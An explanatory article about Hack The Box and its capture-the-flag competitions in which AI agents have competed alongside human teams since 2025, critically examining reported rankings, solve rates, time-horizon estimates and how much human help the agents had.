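# Hack The Box and Its AI-versus-Human Hacking Competitions

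## The company and how its competitions work

Hack The Box is a British company that trains people in computer security by giving them systems to break into. It also runs hacking competitions, and since March 2025 it has let AI agents enter them alongside human teams. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, and acts on the results. Readers can easily confuse an agent's rank in a field of human teams with what an agent can do without human help, or with how much AI adds to a team of people.

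### History and size

Haris Pylarinos, a systems and network engineer, launched Hack The Box in 2017. He told Deslandes (2024), in *Haris Pylarinos, CEO, Hack The Box*, that he had learned to hack as a boy by experimenting. He thought training courses were out of date by the time they came out, while criminals practised on live banks and hospitals, so he built simulated computers for people to attack and added points and rankings. *Hack The Box raises £1.03 million Seed Investment from Marathon Venture Capital* (UK Tech News, 2019) reports that the early site had no sign-up form and newcomers had to hack their way in.

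James Hooker, a software engineer, and Aris Zikopoulos, a business developer, soon joined Pylarinos as co-founders. The Recursive describes the founders as two Greeks and a Briton. Hack The Box's current About page, *Redefining Cyber Mastery*, calls only Pylarinos a founder. *Company Overview for HACK THE BOX LTD (10826193)*, from the UK company register Companies House, lists an incorporation date of 20 June 2017 and an address in Folkestone, Kent. The site is a little older, since the company celebrated two years from launch on 1 April 2019. The company moved its registered office to Stratford in east London in March 2025, according to the company-data service Endole.

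Investors have put more than $66 million into Hack The Box, according to the company (Hack The Box, 2025). Most of it came in the last of three funding rounds, which Carlyle led (Carlyle, 2023). Hack The Box (2021) announced the second round.

| Date | Round | Lead investor | Members reported at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | $1.3 million seed | Marathon Venture Capital | 120,000 |
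| April 2021 | $10.6 million Series A | Paladin Capital Group | over 500,000 |
| January 2023 | $55 million Series B | Carlyle | over 1.7 million |

The early products were mostly about attack. In September 2025 the company bought LetsDefend, a defensive training site that started in 2021 and had 320,000 users. Its learners work in a simulated security operations centre, the office where analysts watch a company's network for intruders. The companies did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box acquires LetsDefend to expand ‘blue team’ training ecosystem* (2025).

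By July 2026 Hack The Box (2026) was reporting more than 800 enterprise customers and a community of over 4.3 million "security professionals". On its About page, the company calls the same 4.3 million "platform members", which is a more accurate term because complete beginners can join. The company has about 300 staff, more than half of them in Greece.

### What it sells, and to whom

Hack The Box's oldest product is its labs, a library of vulnerable machines and smaller puzzles. The company's own counts range from 742 labs to more than 1,500. Anyone can attack newly released machines for free, and a subscription gives access to the back catalogue. The company's *HTB Labs pricing update* (2025) set the price at $25 a month or $223 a year.

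Academy, which dates from 2020, offers structured courses. Its more than 350 modules include a series, developed with Google, on attacking AI systems. A few modules are free. Hack The Box's *Pricing changes on HTB Academy* lists monthly plans at $10 for students and $30 to $125 for everyone else, starting on 12 October 2026.

Individuals can enter the big public competitions for free, and some of these competitions offer prizes worth thousands of dollars. Employers pay for managed training programmes, private competitions for their staff, and reports on what each person has learned. The annual price depends on the number of seats and the modules they choose. In a study commissioned by Hack The Box, Forrester estimated that the subscription would cost a composite company with about 200 users $272,000 over three years.

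In October 2026 Hack The Box also launched an enterprise edition of HTB AI Range, in which organisations test their own AI agents on security tasks, according to *Hack The Box launches AI range for enterprise security teams* (Lagonsin, 2026). Because the company sells both human training and AI testing, it has a commercial interest in the findings it publishes about either. Strong results for agents help to sell AI testing, and results in which people remain indispensable help to sell courses. Sometimes the same result helps to sell both. In Hack The Box's LetsDefend announcement (2025), the chief product officer, Gerasimos Marketos, cited recent competitions in which AI had rivalled top human teams, then assured learners that this was "a head start" for them and no threat.

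### How a competition works

A capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, is a hacking contest in which teams look for hidden strings of text, called flags, by breaking programs or systems that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. Teams earn points by submitting the flags on the competition site. A correct flag is accepted as proof without anyone judging the method, so a submission doesn't show who or what found the flag.

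CTFBridge's *Supported Platforms*, the documentation of a tool that connects to CTF sites, classes Hack The Box's events as Jeopardy-style. In this format the teams face a board of separate challenges, sorted by category and difficulty, and no opponent attacks or defends. The usual categories are these:

- Cryptography: recover a message that someone has encrypted badly.
- Reverse engineering: work out what a finished program does without its source code.
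- Web: find a hole in a website, such as a login form that accepts database commands.
- Binary exploitation, or "pwn": feed a running program input that makes it do something its author never intended, often by corrupting its memory.
- Forensics: reconstruct what happened from the traces of an attack, such as a disk image or a recording of network traffic.

Events add other categories to these five. *HTB Business CTF Write-ups* (André, Amic and colleagues, 2021) also lists cloud systems and "fullpwn", in which the target is a whole machine. The write-ups are by players from the security firm Synacktiv, which came second in Hack The Box's first Business CTF in July 2021. Each challenge also has a difficulty label, with Very Easy and Easy at the bottom of the scale.

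Under the scoring rules in Hack The Box's *What is a CTF?*, a challenge might start at 300 base points plus 700 bonus points and lose value as more teams solve it, so its points reflect how hard it turns out to be. The rules are inconsistent about whether the first team to solve a challenge earns extra points. An early paragraph describes such a bonus, but a later one says the current system doesn't have one. If the later paragraph is right, two teams that have solved the same challenges should have the same score, and the team that finished its last challenge first wins the tie.

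Once several teams have solved every challenge, their ranking depends only on speed. The clock starts for everyone at the same moment, so time spent sleeping counts against a team as much as time spent working. This gives an advantage to AI agents, which don't need sleep. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August 2026 that median solve times were dropping and more teams were completing every challenge.

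### From file to flag

In an invented example, the board lists a cryptography challenge called "Locked Note", rated Very Easy, with the description "I locked my note with a single number." The team downloads two files. One is a short program that turns each character of a secret message into its standard numeric code, combines each code with the same secret number using an operation called XOR, and writes out the results. The other file contains those results: 98, 126, 104, 81, 94, 93, 27, 73, 79, 87.

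XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. The encryption is weak because applying XOR twice with the same number gives back the original. The team does not know the secret number, but it knows from the event's rules that every flag begins with "HTB{". The code for H is 72 and the first number in the file is 98, so the secret number must be 72 XOR 98, which is 42. The second character confirms this, since 126 XOR 42 is 84, the code for T. The team can then decode the rest of the flag with two lines of Python.

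```
data = [98, 126, 104, 81, 94, 93, 27, 73, 79, 87]
print("".join(chr(n ^ 42) for n in data))
```

The script prints `HTB{tw1ce}`. The team submits that string and the site awards the points.

An AI agent can follow the same steps. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The harness gives the model the description, the list of files and the tools it may use. The model answers with a command, such as one that prints the program's source code. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes the two-line script, the harness runs it, and the flag appears in the output for the model to submit. If the site rejects a flag, the harness adds the rejection to the text and the model tries something else. This continues until the site accepts a flag or the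 agent runs out of time or money.

Harnesses vary widely, so a competition score reflects both the model and its harness. For example, one harness might keep notes from earlier attempts or run ten copies of the model at once, while another might do neither.

### Local files and remote machines

Everything needed for "Locked Note" is in the download, so an agent can make unlimited attempts to solve it offline and use the competition site only to submit the flag. Other challenges also involve a remote server. For example, the organisers might put the flag on a server and hand out only the source code of the program running there. The team would study the code, build an attack against its own copy, and then use it on the server. Backtrack, a binary exploitation challenge from the 2021 Business CTF, came with both the compiled program and its source code.

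Hack The Box uses two kinds of remote target. Most categories use Docker instances, small isolated environments that the site starts on request. A team connects to them directly, using an internet address and port number, and can run as many as it wants. Fullpwn challenges use complete virtual machines, which a team can reach only through a VPN, an encrypted link into the company's internal network. The site limits how many of these machines a team can run at a time. Teammates share both kinds of target, so if one of them crashes a target, the others lose it too.

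An agent whose harness has no network access can attempt only the local challenges. An agent with access still has to start the target, join the VPN if there is one, and adapt when an attack that worked on the local copy fails on the real server. A low score on remote challenges can therefore result from the harness as much as from the model's lack of hacking skill.

### Connecting an agent to the board

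Before June 2025, anyone who wanted an agent to operate the competition site had to write custom code for each action. On 16 June 2025 the company announced a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools. According to *Introducing the MCP Server for CTF competitions at Hack The Box* (b3rt0ll0, pzyc0 and Gmar, 2025), an agent can use the server to browse events, follow scores, see how many teams have solved each challenge, start and stop remote targets, and submit flags and find out immediately whether they are correct. The agent still needs a harness with a command line to do the hacking itself. Access widened on 28 July, when all players gained the ability to generate a personal token, a kind of password that links an AI tool to their account (b3rt0ll0, 2025, *Integrating AI tools into cyber team assessments*).

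The company had first tried the connection on its own staff, with ten challenges at the two lowest difficulty levels. Most participants used a model as an adviser and made the decisions themselves. The winner, who had no security background, finished all ten in 38 minutes. One entrant was an agent working almost alone. *Attack of the Agents* (b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0, 2025) reports that the agent used MCP to look up point values and submission statistics, went for the easier challenges first, and solved four of the ten. b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0 compare the winner's 38 minutes with an average solve time of 4.3 hours in the wider community, but the event never had more than six people playing at once, and it is unclear whether the community average comes from the same challenges. The agent's score is now out of date. In 2026 the security firm OtterSec judged in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that publicly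 available models had become better than the average CTF player, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Organisers decide how much AI use to allow. Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* lists three settings: Disabled, the default, which forbids AI; Enabled, which makes it optional; and MCP Only, which admits only participants who connect through MCP. Disabled shuts off the connection, but a player can still paste a challenge into a chatbot. In June 2025, b3rt0ll0 and colleagues wrote that 63% of players in a community survey used tools such as ChatGPT during events. Six weeks later, b3rt0ll0 wrote that the same 63% used them in their daily tasks, which is a weaker claim. If the first version is right, most players in supposedly human teams were already getting some help from a model.

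## AI agents ranked against human teams in March 2025

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, brought AI agents into two Hack The Box competitions in March 2025. AI vs. Humans was a small event that Palisade designed for the purpose. Cyber Apocalypse, a week later, was a large public competition with an added track for AI. The agents ran on models of that time, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

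### Why Palisade held open contests

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model on a task. Testers who use poor tools or a clumsy prompt will underestimate the model. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), research indicates that good elicitation can improve results as much as training a model with five to twenty times the computing power.

Palisade thought that published tests had repeatedly made this mistake. The first published success rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking challenges, was 40%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o later reached 92% with a better harness. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, Google's Project Naptime likewise reached 100% on the memory attacks in another test, CyberSecEval 2, by changing the set-up.

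Safety organisations usually elicit AI capabilities in-house, so the result depends on one team's ideas and patience. Palisade proposed "elicitation bounties" instead, in which an organiser offers prizes and outside teams compete to get the best performance from any models they choose. Running the contest alongside a human one also provides thousands of human solve times, which are expensive to collect in a laboratory.

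### AI vs. Humans

AI vs. Humans ran for 48 hours from 14 to 16 March, with $7,500 in prizes. It had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, describes their difficulty as ranging from Very Easy to Medium. Teams could solve all of them from downloaded files, without connecting to a remote machine. Palisade had tested its own agent on older Hack The Box-style challenges and aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half.

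According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and a sixth solved 18. The best AI team was CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source harness from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. Hack The Box ranks it 20th of 403 teams, directly behind the 19 human teams that solved every challenge.

*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), a paper by the agent's builders, reports that CAI was the sixth-fastest entrant over the first three hours, after which they switched it off. It solved one challenge, ThreeKeys, four minutes before any other team. It won the $750 prize for the best AI because it submitted its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team.

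CAI's team had spent about 500 hours on its system. Another entrant, Imperturbable, spent 17 hours adjusting prompts for two existing agents, EnIGMA and Claude Code. Anthropic entered Claude with "little-to-no effort", according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). Claude also solved 19 challenges, so CAI's hundreds of extra hours of harness design earned it no more flags than Claude on challenges this easy. The two entries may have used the same model, since CAI's builders had found Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best of seven models in their own tests.

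The published counts differ slightly. The Decoder, following Palisade, reports six AI teams and seven agents, four of which solved 19 challenges. Hack The Box reports eight teams, five of which solved 19. If Palisade's count left out one entry with 19 solves, that would explain why it has seven agents rather than eight, and four with 19 solves rather than five. Sources also differ on CAI's rank. *Cybersecurity AI*, a later paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), puts it 21st of 163 teams.

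### The challenge that no agent solved

Every AI team failed the same challenge, and Hack The Box suggested two possible reasons. Solvers may have had to run a program and copy data out of its memory, which the company thought agents could not do because they only read code. Or the program's instructions may have been too scrambled for a model to put back in order. Later in the same article, the company blamed "the format of the data" and recommended giving agents vision, which fits neither explanation.

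The first guess is mistaken about how agents work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave CAI a tool for running Linux commands, so it could execute a program and inspect it as it ran. Heavy scrambling remains a possible explanation, but a simpler one is that the challenge was hard for people too. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that only about 14% of participating human teams solved it, the lowest rate for any of the 20 challenges.

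Claude's final position, 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams, supports this. If 19 teams had perfect scores, the next 11 places went to four AI teams and seven human teams, and those human teams had presumably also got stuck at 19 challenges. The agents' failures were also not independent, since their builders were choosing from the same few models. Five agents missing one hard challenge is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot specific to AI.

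### Cyber Apocalypse

Cyber Apocalypse ran from 21 to 26 March and drew 18,369 people in 8,129 teams. It had 62 challenges in 11 categories, and some contained several flags, for a total of 77. About two thirds of the challenges needed a connection to a remote machine, and Palisade had not built its own harness for that. Of the four agents that took part, CAI again did best, solving 20 challenges and finishing 859th.

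CAI's builders say that it ranked 22nd after three hours, with 30 flags, and that they then switched it off. Their later paper reports 20 challenges solved in the three-hour window, and Palisade also counted 20 at the end of the event. CAI therefore added nothing after the third hour, which supports the builders' account of switching it off. The builders are the only source for the rank of 22nd. The same paper says that CAI used three of 72 available hours, but the event ran from 21 to 26 March, or about 120 hours.

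It is harder to say where CAI would have finished if it had kept running. Early rankings favor an agent that starts at full speed while some human teams are asleep or at work. In June 2025, Claude entered a competition that Airbnb held for technology companies and solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and dropped to 39th of about 180. CAI might also have slowed down and lost places.

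CAI competed for three hours at each event, solving 19 challenges at AI vs. Humans and 20 at Cyber Apocalypse. Its success rate fell from 95% to 32% partly because the second event had three times as many challenges, so 32% is a poor estimate of what it could solve with more time. Stopping early is also a problem for elicitation bounties. Palisade wanted to find the best performance that outside teams could get from a model, but the strongest team stopped after three hours.

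### A rank depends on who is counted

Registration for these competitions is open and free, and many teams sign up but never solve anything. Counting those teams improves the percentile of every team that solved a challenge. The table gives each rank twice, first as a share of all registered teams and then as a share of active ones. For AI vs. Humans and PicoCTF, a competition for school and university students, "active" means that a team solved at least one challenge. For Cyber Apocalypse, the number of active teams is Palisade's count of teams that took part.

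| Competition | Entrant and place | Share of registered teams | Share of active teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI vs. Humans | CAI, 20th | top 5% of 403 | top 13% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI, 859th | top 11% of 8,129 | top 22% of 3,994 |
| PicoCTF | Claude, 297th | top 3% of 10,460 | top 5% of 6,533 |

Hack The Box counted teams in two different ways in the same article. It ranked CAI among all 403 teams, but when it reported that about 12% of human teams had solved everything, it counted only the 150 or so that were active. The 19 perfect scores are just under 5% of all 403 teams. Axios repeated the 12% without saying that it left out inactive teams.

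The active count is the better base for comparing an agent with people who tried, though it includes beginners who solved only one Very Easy challenge. Comparing agents with the best teams avoids this problem. In Palisade's AI vs. Humans chart, which The Decoder reproduces, the median of the top three agents rises at almost the same pace as the median of the top ten human teams. Players on those teams credited years of competition experience and familiarity with the standard techniques for their performance. So the leading agents were about as fast as experienced players on these 20 challenges, except for the last one, which the agents did not solve.

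Some of the human teams probably used AI too. A competition player wrote in a May 2026 essay, *The CTF scene is dead*, that once GPT-4 arrived, players could paste many medium-difficulty challenges into ChatGPT and get a solution within minutes. AI vs. Humans consisted of challenges of that kind. Any such help would have raised the human scores, making the agents rank lower than they would have against unaided people.

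A more serious problem is that Palisade picked challenges that suited AI, leaving out remote machines and whole categories such as web hacking, so the result doesn't represent hacking in general. But the selection alone doesn't account for the agents' scores, because Palisade had aimed for a success rate of about half and most agents solved nearly all the challenges. Palisade, which specialises in elicitation, had therefore underestimated other people's agents.

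### How much the people did

People wrote the harnesses, chose the prompts, launched the agents and decided when to stop them. Critics of the "AI versus human" label have argued that these were really teams of skilled people using AI. The objection has some force for CAI. Its builders describe a "mostly autonomous" set-up with minimal human supervision, which doesn't show how often anyone stepped in. Their software lets a person interrupt the agent at any point, and they write that well-timed human guidance improves its results, especially on difficult cryptography and reverse engineering.

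Anthropic's entry is better evidence of what an agent could do alone, because Keane Lucas, the researcher responsible for it, only prepared and started it. He was moving house when the competition opened, started Claude 32 minutes late, and then went back to the move. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, using tools to read the files and submit flags, and solved 19 of the 20.

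The 32-minute delay hurt Claude's ranking because speed separated teams with equal scores. Anthropic calculated that with a punctual start Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. It had kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes of its run. In Hack The Box's ranking, an agent that beat CAI would have finished 20th or better, so Anthropic must have ordered the teams a little differently. The delay was longer than the gap between the first and second AI teams, so the order among the agents depended heavily on when each one started.

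### Claude in other competitions

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in the first half of 2025, and the results varied enormously.

| Date (2025) | Competition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 February | Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, qualifier | 10th of 28 |
| 7–17 March | PicoCTF | 297th of 10,460, with 32 of 41 challenges |
| 14–16 March | AI vs. Humans | 30th of 161, with 19 of 20 challenges |
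| 28 March | Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, regional | 6th of 9 |
| 4 April | PlaidCTF | no challenges solved |
| 12–14 April | DEF CON CTF qualifier | no challenges solved |
| 24–26 June | Airbnb | 39th of about 180, with 15 of 30 challenges |

Claude solved 19 of the 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans, but within a month it failed every challenge at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, which are among the hardest hacking competitions. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. AI vs. Humans had no challenges above Medium difficulty, so Claude's score there could not show how far it still was below the best human hackers.

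Claude failed in different ways in the two defence competitions, in which teams protect a network against live attackers. One server played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The fish were drawn in text characters, which filled the limited amount of text Claude could process at once. The harness then passed a summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which had no record of trying to log in. A person would have pressed Control-C to stop the animation. In the qualifier, after hours of summarising its own summaries, Claude began writing philosophical notes about the nature of security instead of defending the network.

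According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), some kinds of challenge were still harder for AI in April 2026, such as puzzles that depend on guesswork, which human players tend to dislike, and challenges that require a deep understanding of poorly documented software.

### The one-hour time horizon

A rank changes with the field, so Palisade also expressed the agents' ability in hours of human work. It used a method from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete. The 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. For Cyber Apocalypse the calculation goes like this:

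1. Choose a reference group of human teams, such as the top 1%, and find the group's median solve time for each challenge.
2. Mark each challenge according to whether AI solved it.
3. Fit a curve that gives the probability of an AI solve for each length of human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is a logistic function, which Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, writes as follows:

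```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))
```

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the challenge's difficulty, which METR's method measures as the logarithm of the human time. The parameter a sets how steeply the probability of success falls as challenges get longer. When β equals θ, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so the time horizon is the human time whose logarithm equals θ.

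With the top 1% of teams as the reference group, the AI success curve crosses 50% at about 1.3 hours. Palisade summarised its finding as an ability to "reliably" solve challenges that take a median participant an hour or less, though "reliably" is generous because AI fails half the time at the threshold.

The horizon depends on which human teams are used as the reference group. If another group solved every challenge in half the time, each β and the fitted θ would fall by log 2 and the horizon would halve, even though the agents had solved the same challenges. Ordinary players are slower than the top 1%, so they should give a longer horizon. But Palisade's figure for a median participant is one hour, which is shorter than its 78 minutes for the top teams, so the one-hour figure is probably a loose rounding of the 78-minute result.

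Solve times from a competition are also imprecise, because the site records when a team submits a flag rather than how long the team worked on it. A team of five may attempt five challenges at once, while a solo player takes them in turn. If the clock for every challenge starts with the event, the solo player's time for the last challenge includes the time spent on all the earlier ones. This makes challenges look longer than they are and inflates the estimate of the AI's horizon. CAI's early exit lowers the estimate, because challenges it had no time to attempt count as failures.

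Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking and command-line tasks in July 2025 and got a horizon of six minutes for the best models, some of which were newer than those available in March. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, far less elicitation than CAI had received. Peters also used different human times, most of them estimated with AI assistance and guided by how long the first team took to solve a challenge. Peters thought these unusually fast times might explain much of the short horizon. The two uses of METR's method that year gave results that differed thirteenfold, which is a good reason to treat Palisade's figure of an hour as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

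Later measurements are much higher. In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, tested ten professional security experts for comparison and put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI uses a stricter threshold of 80% success. In May 2026, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. Each task would take experts at least eight hours, and AISI had no tasks long enough to find the model's limit.

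## AI working alone and AI working with people

An autonomous agent works on a challenge without human help until it finds the flag or gives up. A supervised agent also does the hacking itself, but a person watches it, restarts it or tells it to try something else. A person using AI as an assistant stays in charge and gives the model parts of the job, such as explaining code or writing a script. All three approaches can earn the same points.

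In Hack The Box's 2025 staff trial, the agent working almost alone solved four challenges, while the winner, who used AI as an assistant, solved all ten. b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0 took the agent's result as a reminder that tougher problems still need human expertise, but the challenges were easy and the winner had no security background. The trial compared only one agent with one winner, so at most it suggests that human guidance helped a model of that time.

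### Who did the work at NeuroGrid

In November 2025, NeuroGrid gave human and AI teams the same 36 challenges and 72 hours to solve them. The two groups competed in separate brackets, and the AI teams had to start targets and submit flags through MCP. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 120 AI teams and 958 human teams attempted at least one challenge, and the AI teams worked with a "human in the loop". In its press release, Hack The Box said only that the AI teams often worked with a human in the loop.

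0ca, who built BoxPwnr, the agent that came fifth, describes the event differently in *Neurogrid CTF*, calling it an AI-only competition and BoxPwnr an autonomous agent that needed no manual intervention. But the write-up also lists 30 challenges that 0ca's models solved, one only partly, and the work covers all three approaches.

| How 0ca ran the models | Challenges |
| --- | --- |
| BoxPwnr's automatic runs | 18 |
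| Claude Code and Codex, with encouragement when they gave up | 7 |
| Interactive sessions in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI | 5 |

0ca labels the Cursor sessions "Human-in-the-Loop" but also says that no challenge was solved manually. Both can be true if the model wrote every attack while 0ca guided it, but then the result as a whole wasn't autonomous. 0ca also influenced the 18 automatic solves by deciding to pay for stronger models after a free one, Grok 4.1 Fast, had solved eight challenges. The stronger models solved the other ten.

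The winning entry was CAI, whose builders call it autonomous but also write that people were "teleoperating" it. So neither entry clearly shows what an agent can do alone. Imperial College London set a stricter rule for a contest in September 2026, penalizing any human intervention during the five-and-a-half-hour run.

### The best AI team and the best human team

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI captured 41 of 45 flags, which is probably the same result counted by flag instead of by challenge. Some challenges had several flags, including a forensics challenge with five. If the four flags CAI missed each belonged to a different challenge, it completed the other 32.

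There were three challenges that no AI team solved, two in binary exploitation and one in blockchain, a category about programs that run on a shared public ledger. 0ca suspects that poor tools caused some of the trouble with binary exploitation, because the debugger prints so much text that it fills up what a model can process at once. The same models might have solved these challenges with a better harness.

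CAI solved 15 challenges in its first hour and led from the sixth hour onwards. Its builders had switched it off after three hours in each of the March events. They then redesigned it to recover from errors and keep its place in long sessions, and this time they let it run for 43 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI scored 10,517 points in 64 minutes and that human teams needed more than 24 hours to do the same, a twentyfold difference. But earlier in the paper they identify the competitor that needed 24 hours as 0ca, whose entry was also an AI. 0ca had started with the free model and held back the expensive ones to save money. The twentyfold figure therefore compares two AI entries with different budgets and is not evidence about human speed.

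### How large the advantage was

Hack The Box reports that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as human teams. The figure is a mean of ratios. For each challenge, the company divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that solved it, and then averaged the results across challenges:

```
advantage = average over challenges of
            (share of AI teams that solved it / share of human teams that solved it)
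```

This gives every challenge equal weight, so popular ones can't dominate the result, but a challenge that very few people solved can have an enormous ratio. diemoeve, a solo player who finished in the human top four, reports in *Neurogrid CTF* that only three human teams, or 0.31% of the 958, solved a secure coding challenge about a bus ticketing system. If, hypothetically, six AI teams (5%) solved it, the ratio would be 16, which would add 0.44 to the average for all 36 challenges. A fourth human solve would have cut the ratio to 12. 0ca's entry did solve this challenge, and Hack The Box found its largest AI advantage, 5.15-fold, in secure coding.

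The 3.2 also includes teams that tried a challenge and never solved anything. Of the active teams, 87 of the 120 AI teams and 441 of the 958 human teams solved at least one challenge. Among those, the average AI team solved 27% of the challenges and the average human team 16%, which is a ratio of 1.7. Adding the teams with no solves lowers both averages, but it lowers the human one more:

- AI teams: 27% × 87/120 = 19.6%
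- Human teams: 16% × 441/958 = 7.4%

The ratio of these averages is about 2.7. Most of the remaining gap between 2.7 and 3.2 presumably comes from averaging the ratios instead of taking the ratio of the averages. Much of the headline advantage therefore comes from human teams that solved nothing, and some of it from the choice of average.

In its press release, Hack The Box attributed the 16% to "top human-only teams". That can't be right, because 16% of 36 is fewer than six challenges.

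Among the top 5% of teams on each side, the mean of ratios was 1.69. This matches 27% divided by 16%, but it is a separate calculation, based on only six AI entries (5% of 120). The advantage would also have to shrink among the best teams regardless of how much AI contributed, because no team can solve more than all of the challenges. If the best human teams solve 60% of them, for example, no team can solve more than 1.67 times as many.

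The gap in speed showed the opposite pattern. For each challenge, Hack The Box compared the median solve times of the teams that solved it, and found AI teams in the top 5% about 4.1 times as fast as their human counterparts. The press release described this as "up to 4.1x more output", although the solve rate of those teams was only 1.69 times as high. Agents can also work on many challenges at once and through the night, so a shorter elapsed time doesn't necessarily mean less work per challenge.

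Among all teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Both could be correct if one figure is a median and the other a mean, because a few agents stuck in loops would raise the mean time. Hack The Box did find that its weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck.

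The company also concluded that creativity remains a human strength, citing "near-parity" among elite teams in coding and reverse engineering. But its ratios for those categories, 2.09 and 2.17, still put AI well ahead. 0ca's models solved four challenges in each category, including the Hard ones, and the free model alone solved all four in coding. Hack The Box found a four- to fivefold AI advantage in categories including blockchain, which had one of the three unsolved challenges.

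### Why NeuroGrid can't isolate the effect of AI

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind, but teams chose which side to enter. An AI team needed a working agent that could use MCP, and some entrants had spent months building one. The human competition was easier to join, and more than half of its active teams solved nothing. The AI teams may have had more skilled hackers, who would have done better even without AI.

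Secret AI use in the human competition would have the opposite effect. *The no-LLM policy*, from another competition, LakeCTF, acknowledges that organisers cannot fully enforce the ban because a player can always run a model locally. To isolate the effect of AI, an organiser would have to randomly assign similar teams to play with or without it, and then check that they complied. To measure what a supervisor adds, the organiser would also need a group of agents that nobody was allowed to help.

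### Project Nightfall

Hack The Box's annual competition for company teams ran from 15 to 20 May 2026 as Project Nightfall, with up to 30 players per team. Its "Hybrid Mode" rules allowed players to use AI to summarise files, suggest ideas and write scripts, but put fully or partly autonomous solves outside the event's scope. Hack The Box could ask leading teams to explain their solutions and could deny prizes to teams that had obviously automated too much.

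Teams could also register accounts for agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 such accounts on 54 teams, though only 46 of the accounts were active. They made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had one, as did 33 of the top 100.

These counts are a weak measure of how much the teams used AI. If a player had Claude Code solve a challenge and then submitted the flag from an ordinary account, the flag would count as human work. Teams had a reason to do this, because the rules discouraged automation and a solve from an agent account could look like it. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, concludes that the teams most in need of help mostly didn't use AI, but the data show only that those teams rarely registered an agent. The article's headline result comes from NeuroGrid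 and was already nine months old when the article appeared in August 2026.

Hack The Box compared Project Nightfall with the two previous years of the same competition.

| Year | Teams that solved everything | Median time of a solve after the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 2 | 26.1 hours |
| 2025 | 3 | 16.3 hours |
| 2026 | 15 | 13.8 hours |

About four fifths of the fall in solve times came between 2024 and 2025, while nearly all the increase in full completions came a year later. Better agents could explain the increase in completions, since they would help most with the last few hard challenges. But the number and mix of challenges, the teams and their preparation also changed, and Hack The Box acknowledges that it can't separate these causes with its data.

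Stronger evidence comes from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's hacking competition. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top 50 teams all solved every challenge in 2026, whereas 1,500 points had separated first place from fiftieth a year earlier. The median time before someone first solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five. The paper considers whether the challenges had become easier, answers had leaked or stronger players had joined, but none of these explanations fitted the pattern. For example, leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but these solves came as soon as the competition opened.

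### Whether the person needs expertise

Hack The Box argues that AI multiplies expertise without replacing it. It notes that the speed advantage at NeuroGrid grew towards the top of the rankings, and it divides the results into career stages, with the top 5% representing elite professionals. But competition rank is a poor guide to seniority, since a student with a free weekend may finish above an expert who can only spare an hour. The company also says, correctly, that neither NeuroGrid nor Project Nightfall supports removing human oversight. However, neither event compared supervised agents with unsupervised ones, so the results don't show how much the oversight helped.

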